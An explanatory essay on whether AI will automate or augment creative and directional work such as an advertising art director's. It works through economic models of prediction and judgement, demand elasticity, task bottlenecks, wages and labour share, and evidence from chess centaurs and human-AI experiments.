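# Will AI take over creative and directional work? Cases that test the line between augmentation and automation

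## What counts as augmentation, automation and directional work

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write text, make pictures, edit video and program computers from written instructions, often well enough that a client would pay for the result. A separate question is whether they will also take over from the people who give the instructions, who have the ideas, judge which result is good and decide what the work is for. Economists, AI researchers and the companies that sell the systems disagree about how much of this directional work AI will do, partly because they use two words loosely. Augmentation roughly means that AI helps a person work, and automation roughly means that AI does the work instead.

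### The parts of one job

An advertising art director is responsible for how a campaign looks. The United States had about 135,000 art directors of all kinds in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Art Directors*, and 62 per cent were self-employed. Their median pay was $111,040 a year, against $61,300 for graphic designers, whose work they often oversee. O*NET OnLine's *Art Directors*, an entry in a US government database of occupations, lists sixteen tasks for the job. Apart from management tasks such as hiring staff and negotiating with printers, most fall into four kinds of work.

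| Kind of work | Tasks on the O*NET list |
|---|---|
| Carrying out a design | Create custom illustrations; complete layouts for printing; draw detailed storyboards |
| Having the idea | Formulate the basic layout or presentation approach |
| Judging which version is good | Review and approve artwork and copy that staff have produced |
| Deciding what the campaign is for | Settle objectives, budget and approach with the client |

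A task is a piece of work with a result that somebody can accept or reject, such as one storyboard. A job is a bundle of tasks. Automation is AI use in which the AI does the task to the required standard without a person. Augmentation is AI use that makes a person's work better or faster while the person's contribution still improves the result. If an art director clicks "approve" on a finished advertisement and would never have changed it, that isn't augmentation, because the director contributed nothing.

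Creative work means producing ideas or works that are new and valued. Devising the concept for a campaign is creative work, but resizing the artwork for a billboard is only carrying out a specified design. Judgement means deciding how much each possible outcome is worth, and so which option to take or which result to accept. Directional work means deciding what should be done and why. It includes choosing problems, setting goals, deciding when to stop and writing the brief, the instructions and materials a client gives to whoever does the work. Art directors share directional work with their clients, and their answers to O*NET's survey seem to reflect this. Of those who answered, 53 per cent reported a lot of freedom to make decisions, while 28 per cent reported only limited freedom to set their own tasks, priorities and goals.

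Meta wants to automate most of the work in the table. In Stripe's *A conversation with Mark Zuckerberg*, its chief executive said a business would state its objective, say what it will pay for results and connect its bank account, and Meta would do the rest. "You don't need any creative", he told another interviewer, meaning an advertisement's text and images. Campaign Asia's *Zuckerberg says AI could 'redefine' Meta's ad business* adds that the AI could produce practically endless variations for testing. By June 2026 Meta had announced end-to-end tools that need only context and guidance from advertisers (Hale, 2026, *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools*). If the system works as Zuckerberg described it, AI has the idea, carries out the design and picks the version. The business still decides what it wants, though it may no longer need an art director to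 help it work that out.

### Prediction and judgement

Picking the version looks like judgement, but much of it may be forecasting. The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, separate the two with the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. A decision-maker chooses an action *x* without knowing the state of the world, θ. Each combination of action and state has a payoff, *u*(*x*, θ). A prediction is a signal *s* that sharpens the probabilities of the possible states, and the best action is the one with the highest average payoff under those probabilities:

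max over *x* of ∫ *u*(*x*, θ) d*F*(θ | *s*)

Here *F*(θ | *s*) is the probability distribution over states after the signal arrives. Textbooks usually treat the payoffs as known, but Agrawal and his co-authors ask how people learn them. They call this costly process judgement.

Their example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment that may be fraudulent. Invented figures show how the two parts fit together. Suppose that approving a fraud costs the bank $100 and refusing an honest customer costs it $5 in lost goodwill. The bank should then refuse any payment with more than about a 5 per cent chance of fraud (5 ÷ 105). If refusing an honest customer costs $50 instead, the threshold rises to 33 per cent (50 ÷ 150). The bank should therefore refuse a payment with a 10 per cent chance of fraud in the first case and approve it in the second, although the prediction is the same. Similarly,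 an AI might forecast that one version of a bank's advertisement will draw a fifth more clicks than another, but whether to use it also depends on the payoffs, such as the value of the extra clicks and the harm of looking frivolous.

The model assumes that only people can judge, so nobody can cite it as evidence that people will go on doing so. The same economists, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, had already explained in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that when a person overrules a machine, the decision becomes data, and with enough data the machine can predict what the person would have decided. They named three obstacles: events too rare to supply examples, information that people keep private, and workers who don't want to train their replacement. Ten years of approvals for supermarket promotions would teach a machine a good deal about an art director's taste in such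 promotions, but much less about which campaign to run after a product has poisoned someone.

An AI that ranks its own options blurs the distinction between prediction and judgement. Ranking advertisements by forecast sales is prediction. Ranking them by what a particular art director would approve is also prediction, but the AI is then predicting her judgement, and if it predicts well, it makes the choice she would have made. A person still chooses the criterion for the ranking, but earlier and perhaps without much thought, such as when a business asks for new customers rather than loyal ones or an engineer sets the system to maximise clicks.

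Better AI makes some kinds of judgement less valuable. In the 2018 model, better prediction lowers the value of spotting hidden advantages and raises the value of spotting hidden drawbacks. A person chooses between a safe option and a risky one. When forecasts are poor, the person plays safe, and only discovering a hidden advantage in the risky option would change that. Good forecasts lead the person to take the risky option more often, so it becomes more useful to discover its hidden drawbacks. An art director with good forecasts adds value by seeing why the advertisement with the best forecast should not run.

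Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, reach a more optimistic result about a different skill, noticing that something could be improved, which they call opportunity judgement. If a worker has probability γ of seeing another improvement worth making, and each improvement brings a net gain of *M*, the whole process is worth γ*M* / (1 − γ). A worker with γ of 0.5 produces a value of *M*, and one with γ of 0.8 produces 4*M*. A tool that doubles *M* therefore adds four times as much to the second worker's output as to the first's. This example assumes that the tool doesn't change γ, but the economists also describe generative AI as providing aspects of judgement. If the AI can propose the next improvement, the process can continue after the person runs out of ideas, and the advantage of having better opportunity judgement could shrink.

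### Automation tools and collaboration tools

In *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), the labour economist David Autor and James Manyika of Google classify tools rather than decisions. They describe automation tools, such as dishwashers and automatic transmissions, as closed systems that work without oversight. Collaboration tools, such as chain saws and stethoscopes, are useful only to someone with the relevant skill. An aircraft cockpit has both an autopilot, which flies the plane, and a head-up display, which projects flight data into the pilot's line of sight while the pilot flies.

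An automation tool must work almost flawlessly almost all the time, whereas a collaboration tool can be wrong fairly often and still help. Autor and Manyika also offer a useful test: if a human expert must stand by to prevent a catastrophe, automation has not delivered the promised benefit. They think AI doesn't fit neatly into either category. It can automate or collaborate, depending on its design and how people use it, but it cannot do both at once in the same task.

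Ranking makes that last claim hard to apply. An image generator that gives an art director ten drafts is a collaboration tool. If the AI also scores the drafts and publishes the winner, the same generator is part of an automation tool. Much real use probably falls between these, with the AI recommending a draft and the art director nearly always agreeing. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's 2018 model explains her agreement by limited attention. People do best to concentrate on the decisions where their judgement matters most and let the machine's prediction settle the others, including some that they would have decided better. The machine then has real authority over those other decisions, although the person keeps formal authority.

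A signature is therefore weak evidence of who decided. Under terms that took effect on 30 October 2026, advertisers on Meta are solely responsible for the changes its AI makes to their ads, according to *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk* (Rijo, 2026). So an advertiser can be responsible for an edit she didn't request or notice.

### What people expect

One camp expects AI to do all cognitive work eventually. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) criticizes this as the field's dominant vision, in which large autonomous systems outperform people in more and more areas. Autor and Manyika also criticize what they call an "automation mindset", in which AI copies experts, overtakes them and then replaces them. They find it among people who fear AI as well as among its enthusiasts. This view implies that goal-setting has no special protection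 from automation, since a system better than people at every mental task would also be better at choosing goals. That step is open to dispute, because choosing a goal is partly a skill and partly a matter of who has the right to choose. An AI might well foresee which campaign a shopkeeper would be glad of in a year's time, but better forecasting does not settle who should decide for the shop.

Others expect people to keep judgement and direction. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb make the most detailed case in their 2025 paper, arguing that AI replaces skill in implementation while judgement becomes more valuable. Full automation may even become less likely as tools improve, they argue, because it requires someone to specify the judgement in advance. Autor and Manyika argue from what experts have and current AI lacks, such as tacit knowledge and a sense of context. They wrote in August 2025 that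 AI would probably not be ready to replace experts outright for most of the next decade, a forecast that could prove wrong if AI improves faster than they expect. Even if both arguments are right, the judgement may not stay with the same people. Agrawal and his co-authors noted in a 2019 paper that if machines read medical scans, someone else in the hospital might take over from the radiologist in deciding whether a biopsy is worthwhile. An art director's judgement could pass to the client in the same way.

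In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) sort opinions by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks in its way, such as regulation and the habits of organisations. They write that many heads of AI companies take only the power seriously, and that defenders of existing professions take only the bottlenecks seriously. Kapoor and his co-authors take both seriously. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and how quickly it affects society to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), which counts even electricity as a "normal" technology.

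This view is about speed, and it is compatible with AI eventually doing a great deal of directional work. It also includes a claim that is easier to test, that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks with easily checked answers and its results on open-ended ones. Kapoor and colleagues cite their own early trials, in which expert reviewers rejected research papers that AI had produced. Advertising may complicate this distinction. Whether a campaign is good is an open-ended question, but Meta can count the customers it brought in this week. A business that defines a good campaign by that count has replaced an open-ended task with one whose results are easy to check.

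### Four questions for the evidence

Forecasts about "creative work" or "judgement" are hard to test as they stand. Evidence can answer four narrower questions:

1. Can AI alone match a professional?
2. Does adding a person still improve the result?
3. Who chose the aim?
4. What happened to hours, pay and headcount?

Suppose judges score an art director's campaigns at 70 out of 100 and an AI's at 75, so the AI has matched the professional. The human contribution is the quality of the work they produce together minus the quality of the AI's work alone. If the two together score 82, the art director contributes 7 points, and there is a good reason to keep her. If they score 72 together, her contribution is minus 3. Comparing their separate scores would not distinguish these two cases. Many workplace studies instead measure how much better people perform with AI than without it, which doesn't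 show how much they add to what the AI can do alone.

Neither comparison shows who set the aim. Most tests of AI give it a goal. The Remote Labor Index, for instance, uses freelance projects for which a client has already written the brief. An AI could succeed at every such project without showing whether it can tell which projects are worth commissioning. A person may also choose every aim and add nothing to the work that follows.

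Jobs and pay can rise or fall whatever the other answers are. *Automation versus augmentation*, by Goldfarb, Gans and Agrawal, gives the example of London taxi drivers, most of whom studied for three or four years to memorise the city's streets. Digital maps automated that skill, and taxi drivers' wages fell. The same maps augmented people without the skill, who could now drive for a living. The United States had roughly 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and more than ten times as many people now drive for Uber alone. Augmentation can also reduce employment, if one art director with AI does the work of three and clients want no more campaigns than before. Employment also depends on things other than AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that employment of art directors would grow by 4 per cent between 2024 and 2034, and it expected the move from print to online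 advertising and video to sustain demand.

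## What happens to a job when nine-tenths of it is automated

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told a press briefing in New York that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, "everyone does the 10% of the job". He said that tenth then expands to fill the working day and makes people roughly ten times as productive. Amodei had repeatedly warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar work within years (Fortune, 2026). He credited the more optimistic argument to Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, and Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo.

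An art director's job would fit his description quite well. AI could draw the storyboards and lay out the pages, while she would agree with the client on the campaign's purpose and decide which version may run. But his description leaves open how many art directors there would be, which depends on how many more campaigns clients would buy.

### How demand affects the number of jobs

The usual framework for this question comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. As Gans explains in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, they weigh a displacement effect, in which machines take over people's tasks, against a reinstatement effect, in which innovation creates new tasks that people do better than machines. Automation also lowers costs, which may lead customers to buy more. That extra demand can outweigh the displacement even if no new tasks appear.

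Whether it does depends on demand elasticity, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent. Suppose that labour is the only cost of a campaign, AI is free, and the price falls in step with the labour each campaign needs. AI then cuts that labour by 90 per cent. With an elasticity of 1.5, a price one-tenth as high multiplies the number of campaigns sold by about 32. Each campaign needs a tenth of the labour, so employment rises 3.2-fold. For any elasticity ε, the calculation is:

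new employment ÷ old employment = 10^ε × 1/10 = 10^(ε − 1)

The table repeats it for other amounts of automation. A figure of 1 means that employment stays the same.

| Share of the labour automated | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0.71 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 90 per cent | 0.32 | 1 | 3.2 |
| 99 per cent | 0.10 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 per cent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With an elasticity of 1.5, each improvement in AI creates jobs until the last one, which eliminates them all because campaigns no longer need any labour, however many customers buy. Whether any jobs remain therefore depends on the last tasks, which for an art director are likely to be directional. Amodei seems to expect this drop in jobs. In Wallstreetcn's June 2026 report *Anthropic CEO：AI会让你效率翻倍，但总会取代你的工作*, he describes AI as a lever that multiplies people's efficiency at first and takes over their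 jobs as automation approaches 100 per cent.

The example overstates employment by treating labour as the only cost, which it rarely is. Suppose labour makes up half the cost of a campaign and the rest goes on things AI doesn't make cheaper, such as advertising space. Cutting labour by 90 per cent then lowers the price by only 45 per cent. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise about 2.5-fold and employment falls by three-quarters. The elasticity would have to be nearly 4 for employment to hold steady. The price also falls less if the firm has to pay for the AI or keeps savings as profit. The elasticity is also unlikely to stay the same as the price falls. A restaurant might buy more advertisements at half the price, but at a hundredth of the price it may run out of customers to reach.

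Both outcomes have happened before. Gans cites bank tellers as a reminder that growing demand and reorganised work often come together. In the economist James Bessen's account, cash machines let each American branch manage with fewer tellers, so branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. The machines took over only part of the job, and customers still came to the branch for the rest. Online booking took over much more of the travel agent's job. Employment of travel agents in the United States is now over 60 per cent below its dot-com peak, according to Garicano in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*. Those who stayed moved into expensive, personalised trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 per cent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 per cent in 2025. So the agents who remained did the last tenth of the job, more or less as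 Amodei describes, but there were far fewer of them.

### Why the remaining tenth can become more valuable

So far the remaining work has stayed the same and each person has done it for more campaigns, but a person could instead do it better. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study jobs in which every task is essential and poor work on one spoils the rest. The name comes from the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. The economist Michael Kremer used it in 1993 to describe production in which the qualities of the steps are multiplied together.

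Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the model. A worker has *h* hours to divide among *n* tasks, and the quality of each task is the time spent on it multiplied by a productivity factor, *a*. Before automation she spends *h*/*n* hours on each. If machines then do *k* of the tasks at quality θ, she can divide all her hours among the others:

output before = (*ah*/*n*)^*n*

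output after = θ^*k* × (*ah*/(*n* − *k*))^(*n* − *k*)

Suppose she has ten hours for ten tasks and spends one hour on each. Each task then has a quality of 1, and output is 1. AI takes over nine of the tasks and does them as well as she did. She spends all ten hours on the tenth task, which raises both its quality and output to 10. This "focus" effect produces Amodei's tenfold gain without increasing the number of campaigns.

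The same multiplication makes the gain fragile. If AI does each of its nine tasks at a quality of 0.8, output rises by only a third. At 0.7 it falls by 60 per cent, even though she is now doing the tenth task ten times as well. In *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?*, Krass reports on research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which workers with relevant experience judged the output of 40 language models on thousands of text-based tasks. The models met a minimally sufficient standard 47 to 73 per cent of the time, depending on the type of job. If errors were independent and nobody corrected them, a model with a 73 per cent success rate would get nine tasks in a row right about 6 per cent of the time. The researchers project success rates of 80 to 95 per cent on most such tasks by 2029. At 95 per cent, a model would get all nine right 63 per cent of the time.

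The model also assumes that ten times the attention produces ten times the quality, which is unlikely for most work. If quality rose with the square root of time, the gain would be about threefold instead of tenfold. The gain also depends on the task. An art director would probably learn more about what a client really needs with another week, but another week of looking at two finished posters wouldn't help her much in judging which is better.

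Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual measures of exposure overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another in this way. These measures estimate how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up, and they treat each task as separate. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, the effect on workers depends on the bottleneck task, which people still do and which limits the value of all the others. Better automation of the other tasks makes the person at the bottleneck more valuable, so labour income can rise.

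### Whether firms stop at nine-tenths

In the ten-task example, automating the last task too would be a mistake if AI could do it only as well as the worker did before the other nine were automated. Output would fall from 10 to 1, although the firm would save her pay. To replace her without reducing output, the AI would have to match what she achieves when the last task is her only one.

Cost can also make partial automation the better choice. In work that Krass describes, Neil Thompson, Martin Fleming and their co-authors argue that firms choose how much to automate, from nothing to everything. Pushing AI further eventually costs more than it saves, especially in complicated tasks that few users share. They estimated that the tasks for which computer vision was worth adopting account for less than 4 per cent of US labour compensation. That estimate covers one technology at one set of prices,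 so partial automation may be the best choice today but not in five years.

Imas describes an opposing pressure, in which a firm's incentive to automate grows as the human part of a job shrinks. Suppose automating a task costs $10 million. If people still do 19 other tasks in the job, the firm keeps paying the worker after the investment. If it is the only task left, the firm can eliminate the position. One reader commenting on the essay predicts that white-collar workers will become more and more valuable until they suddenly lose that value. The incentive to automate is strongest in jobs with very few tasks, so Imas worries more about long-distance lorry drivers, who mostly drive, than about management consultants, although consultants score higher on exposure.

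These two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because much depends on whether people can pool the remaining work. Suppose an agency pays each art director $100,000 a year and could automate the last tenth of the job for $30,000 per client. If one director can handle that tenth for ten clients, it costs the agency $10,000 per client and is not worth automating. But if each client insists on its own director, it costs $100,000 per client, and the agency has a strong incentive to automate it.

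Firms may also hand AI some tasks that people do better. *The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2025) treats production as a sequence of steps. AI can carry out several in a row, a "chain", with a person checking only the final result. Suppose that AI drafts an advertisement, chooses among the drafts and finishes the artwork, succeeding nine times out of ten at each step. An art director needs ten minutes to instruct it and check each attempt, whether the attempt covers one step or all three. If she checks every step, each takes 11 minutes on average, allowing for repeats. She could choose among the drafts herself in eight minutes, bringing the total to 30. If she checks only at the end, the chain succeeds 73 per cent of the time and takes her 14 minutes on average, so she saves time by handing over the choice even though she is better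 at it.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI is more likely to carry out a step in a job when it also carries out the neighbouring steps. The paper's 2025 draft found the same pattern when comparing similar steps in different occupations, which makes it less likely that steps suited to AI merely happen to sit together. However, the researchers used a language model to infer the order of the steps in each occupation, so the result depends on how accurate those inferences are.

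Chaining threatens human judgement in the middle of a process more than at either end. Demirer and colleagues write that with very capable AI, the human role shrinks to "asking and judging". They don't think this work has to be badly paid, and they quote the music producer Rick Rubin. He told an interviewer that he had no technical ability and that his confidence in his own taste had helped artists. Rubin is an encouraging example of how much people can earn from their taste, but he is hardly typical.

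### Which tasks go, and who can do the rest

Amodei's remark also leaves open whether the last tenth is the hard part of the job. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) show that this can matter more for pay than how much of the job disappears. They compare two occupations in which computers took over much of the routine work. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of accounting clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, but their average inflation-adjusted hourly pay rose from about $13 to $18. The number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 540,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from about $14.30 to $12.40.

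A worker must be able to do every task that machines leave in a job, so the hardest remaining task limits who qualifies. Software took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks and left them to handle discrepancies and other problems. Fewer people could do the remaining work, and those who could were paid more. Machines took over the more demanding parts of inventory clerks' work, such as tracking and pricing, and left them to count goods and stock shelves. Many more people qualified for that work, and pay fell.

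Autor and Thompson then tested the idea on 303 occupations. They measured expertise by vocabulary, on the theory that tasks described in rare, specialised words usually take more training. When an occupation's expertise requirements rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by 18 per cent, as they report in a later essay, and employment tended to fall. Their model assumes a demand elasticity above 1, but they acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because firms had all the bookkeeping they wanted, as in the left-hand column of the table above.

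The same task can be expert work in one job and supporting work in another. Laying out a page is central to a graphic designer's job, but an art director can delegate it. An image generator could therefore raise the art director's pay and lower the designer's. But if AI can also come up with the ideas and pick the best version, the art director may be left with arranging meetings and passing on the client's comments. More people could do that job, and the client might do without it.

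Automating design work could also make it harder to train art directors, who often start out as designers. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson discuss the same problem for software engineers. AI takes over the basic programming through which juniors used to enter the profession, and firms cannot all hire people who gained their experience elsewhere. Autor and Thompson expect apprenticeships, simulators and similar arrangements to fill the gap if experienced workers are valuable enough, though this may take a while and somebody has to pay for it.

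### Whether AI takes the new tasks too

People whose tasks are automated may find work in new kinds of jobs. Autor and Thompson report that about 60 per cent of US employment in 2018 was in specialities that did not exist in 1940. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* reports that 18 per cent of US workers between 2011 and 2023 held jobs introduced since 1970. US statistical agencies did not recognise "web designer" as a job before 1990 or "social media manager" before 2005, and advertising now employs many people in both.

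However, AI may do the new tasks from the start. Earlier computers followed rules that a programmer had written out, so a new task belonged to people until somebody understood it well enough to specify it, which for some tasks took decades. Modern AI learns from examples and can pick up skills that nobody can put into words. It is also more likely to do the new tasks if they resemble those added in the past. Of the tasks that US occupations gained between 1977 and 2018, 75.6 per cent were abstract, according to Stanford HAI's *Assessing the real impact of automation on jobs*, while most of those they lost were routine. Language models have begun to do abstract work. The long record of new jobs is therefore good evidence that new tasks will appear, but weaker evidence that people will do them.

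Autor and Thompson reply that there is no fixed amount of expertise to master. This is true, but it doesn't establish whether people or AI will master the rest. They also suggest that someone must decide which problems AI should solve and which values it should serve. They acknowledge that new expertise may not develop fast enough, and that it usually benefits different people from those who lost out.

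In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) replies that he expects jobs to change radically, but that no milestone a company reaches in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. If he is right, people have longer to adapt, though the objection could still prove correct eventually.

Other replies hold even if AI does everything quickly and well. Garicano argues that managers hold what economists call residual decision rights, the authority to settle whatever contracts and procedures leave open. If a plumber and an electrician need the same wall on the same day, someone has to decide who waits. The people involved must accept that decision, and it must be possible to sue or dismiss whoever made it. Garicano accepts that AI could in principle acquire this standing, but the courts, registries and licences that give it to people took centuries to build. He also recounts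 Imas's argument that customers sometimes pay more for something because a person made it. In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, the extra amount people would pay for an exclusive good fell by half when a machine had produced it.

I expect these last two arguments to still hold as AI improves, but we can't use either to estimate how many jobs will remain. Even if ten thousand campaigns each need an accountable person, one person may be able to answer for hundreds of them.

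### Pay, inequality and labour's share of income

Workers receive roughly 60 per cent of the value that rich economies produce, and the owners of capital receive the rest. Average pay equals output per worker multiplied by this labour share. If AI tripled output per worker and halved the share to 30 per cent, average pay would still rise by half. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that wages rise and the labour share falls when AI complements people's work, but that wages fall when AI is a perfect substitute for it.

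Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the shift from partial to full automation by asking whether anyone would miss the workers if they stayed at home. While people do tasks that the economy cannot do without, the value of an extra worker grows with total output. If output rises tenfold with the same number of workers, so does their pay. Once machines can do every task, a worker is worth only the computing power she saves. If $2 of computing can do an hour of her work, nobody has a reason to pay her $20 for it, however rich the economy becomes.

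Economists disagree about the labour share even if people remain necessary. Autor cites a model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which some tasks always need people and machines are poor substitutes for those tasks. Machine-made things become so cheap that nearly all spending goes on the human part, and the labour share approaches 100 per cent. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines eventually do every task, and production depends entirely on capital. The labour share can therefore go to either extreme, depending on whether a few tasks stay with people permanently.

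Averages also don't show who gains. Benzell and Myers (2026), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, find that in many cases inequality first falls and then rises as a technology improves. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, trace wage inequality to workers crowding into a narrow set of tasks, which could happen if AI leaves only a few kinds of work to people. Well-paid workers may also be targets for automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) argue that firms are especially keen to automate tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere, for instance because of licensing rules or bargaining power.

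If people lose the remaining tasks too, inequality will depend mainly on who owns the machines. Autor and Thompson point out that most people would have nothing to sell, although beachfront houses and social status would still be scarce. They fear that democracy would be in danger well before that point, and they propose giving everyone a stake in productive assets from birth.

A fall in total labour income could be hard to see in the pay of those still working. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), a job remains human as long as AI cannot do at least one of its core tasks. If every job has ten core tasks and the tasks AI can do are scattered at random, 65 per cent of jobs still need a person when AI can do 90 per cent of all tasks. At 99 per cent, fewer than 10 per cent do. Average income in those jobs may hold up, but total labour income collapses, and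 workers as a group lose their ability to save. Workers who hope to live on income from capital would need to acquire that capital before the collapse.

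## Chess, medicine and experiments on whether a person still adds anything

Suppose a doctor reads 100 X-rays for fractures and gets 60 right, while an AI reads the same X-rays and gets 80 right. The doctor then reads an equally hard set with the AI's answers available and gets 75 right. The AI has raised her score by 15 points, but she still scores 5 points lower than the AI alone. A hospital that compared only the doctor's scores with and without AI would report augmentation and miss that the AI does better alone.

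To find out whether a person still adds anything, a hospital needs an experiment that tests the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Here the two together score 75 and the AI alone scores 80, so the person's contribution is 75 − 80 = −5.

A competent person can make the result worse by settling disagreements with the AI badly. If the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, the X-rays divide as shown in the table below. The last column shows one way she could reach 75.

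| Who would be right alone | X-rays | Right when the doctor decides with AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 48 | 48 |
| Only the AI | 32 | 22 |
| Only the doctor | 12 | 5 |
| Neither | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 75 |

She and the AI disagree on 44 X-rays, and the AI is right on 73 per cent of those. She would have to pick the right side more often than that to add anything, but she does so only 61 per cent of the time. She corrects five of the AI's mistakes but overrides ten of its right answers, which is under-reliance. On the other seven X-rays where she was right, she drops her answer because the AI disagrees, which is over-reliance.

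### Chess

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A year later Kasparov was promoting chess in which each player could consult a computer, and by 2005 there were "freestyle" tournaments that let people use computers however they liked. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* counts eight events in the largest series, which ran until 2008. Players called the teams of people and computers centaurs. According to *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024), the centaurs outperformed both the best people and the best machines.

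Two amateurs with ordinary computers won the 2005 tournament against a field that included grandmasters. *AI in Chess* (2026) quotes Kasparov's conclusion that a weak player with a machine and a better process could beat a strong player with a machine and a worse process. The amateurs were good at choosing which positions to examine and which program to trust. However, the tournament was not a controlled experiment. A team of people and machines could run several programs at once, so part of its advantage may have come from the extra computing rather than from the person.

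Nobody has established exactly when people stopped helping. *AI in Chess*, a synthesis of other people's research, puts the end of the centaur era at about 2014. People may have kept a role for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days to think about each move. A February 2016 reply to a comment by Harvey Friedman, signed Tim, cites an interview with the correspondence player Leonardo Ljubicic and concludes that people still had something to add. Since then engines have become much stronger and most top correspondence games end in draws, so results can hardly reveal a small human contribution. Any such contribution may also be smaller than the gain from using a faster computer.

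The gap between people and engines is easier to see. *AI in Chess* puts it at 820 rating points. Under the standard formula, the weaker side's expected score per game is:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(820/400)) ≈ 0.009

That is less than one point in 100 games. The figure is rough, because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines.

There are still professional chess players. They use engines to prepare their openings and check their analysis, then compete against each other under rules that forbid computer help. Spectators and sponsors pay for a contest between people, so the profession can survive even though people add almost nothing to an engine's choice of the best move. Few advertising clients buy a campaign because they enjoy watching someone make it, so chess is a poor guide to employment for most creative workers. It does show that people can make a real contribution alongside machines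 for a decade or so and then have nothing left to add.

People disagree about whether other work will follow the same path. In a LessWrong discussion started by avturchin, one reader objected that chess, unlike most human activity, has limited options and no hidden information. The writer Gwern, who is sceptical of centaurs, replied that in that case Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen should not have generalised from chess while centaurs were winning. Both points seem fair. The aim of chess is also fixed, so chess cannot show whether people will go on choosing aims.

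### A hundred experiments with earlier AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for this pattern outside chess. They drew 370 comparisons from 106 experiments that were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and reported all three scores. To put very different tasks on one scale, they used Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference in average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary, and corrects for small samples.

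People with AI beat people alone by 0.64, but fell short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23. This benchmark is demanding, because an employer may not know in advance which will be better, and picking the higher of two noisy scores slightly overstates it. Still, on the qualities these researchers measured, an employer would on average have done better to use only the person or only the AI, whichever was better.

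Two tests from one study show how much depends on the person's own ability. Both had the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Help from AI | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +17 |

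Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to trust it. The wider data fit this. When the person was stronger than the AI, the combination beat the person alone by 0.46. When the AI was stronger, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. As AI improves, it will be the stronger of the two on more tasks, as it was with the hotel reviews, which suggests that adding a person will often make the results worse. However, these comparisons are between different experiments, and nobody followed one task as the AI improved.

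The kind of task mattered too. On tasks with a fixed set of options, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27. On open-ended tasks, such as creating a text or a picture, they did better by 0.19. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks was not, since it rested on only 34 comparisons. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that making a picture takes both an idea and a good deal of routine filling-in, so a person and an AI can each do the part that suits them. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the answers.

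These findings mostly describe earlier systems, which classified images or predicted outcomes. Few of the experiments involved AI that could write or draw.

### Newer experiments with generative AI

The same three researchers have since built a review that AI agents update as new experiments appear. The October 2026 edition (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*) covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the experiments that made the comparison, they still did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35.

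Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. In the other nine in ten or so, researchers could have reported augmentation in a case like the X-ray example without anyone noticing that the AI's own score was missing. The experiments that did include the AI alone may also be unusual.

AI alone clearly outperformed people alone on decision tasks, while the two performed about equally well on creation tasks. That parity matters for creative work, but it does not show that a writer or designer still improves what the AI produces. To test that, researchers would need more experiments that also score the work people and AI produce together.

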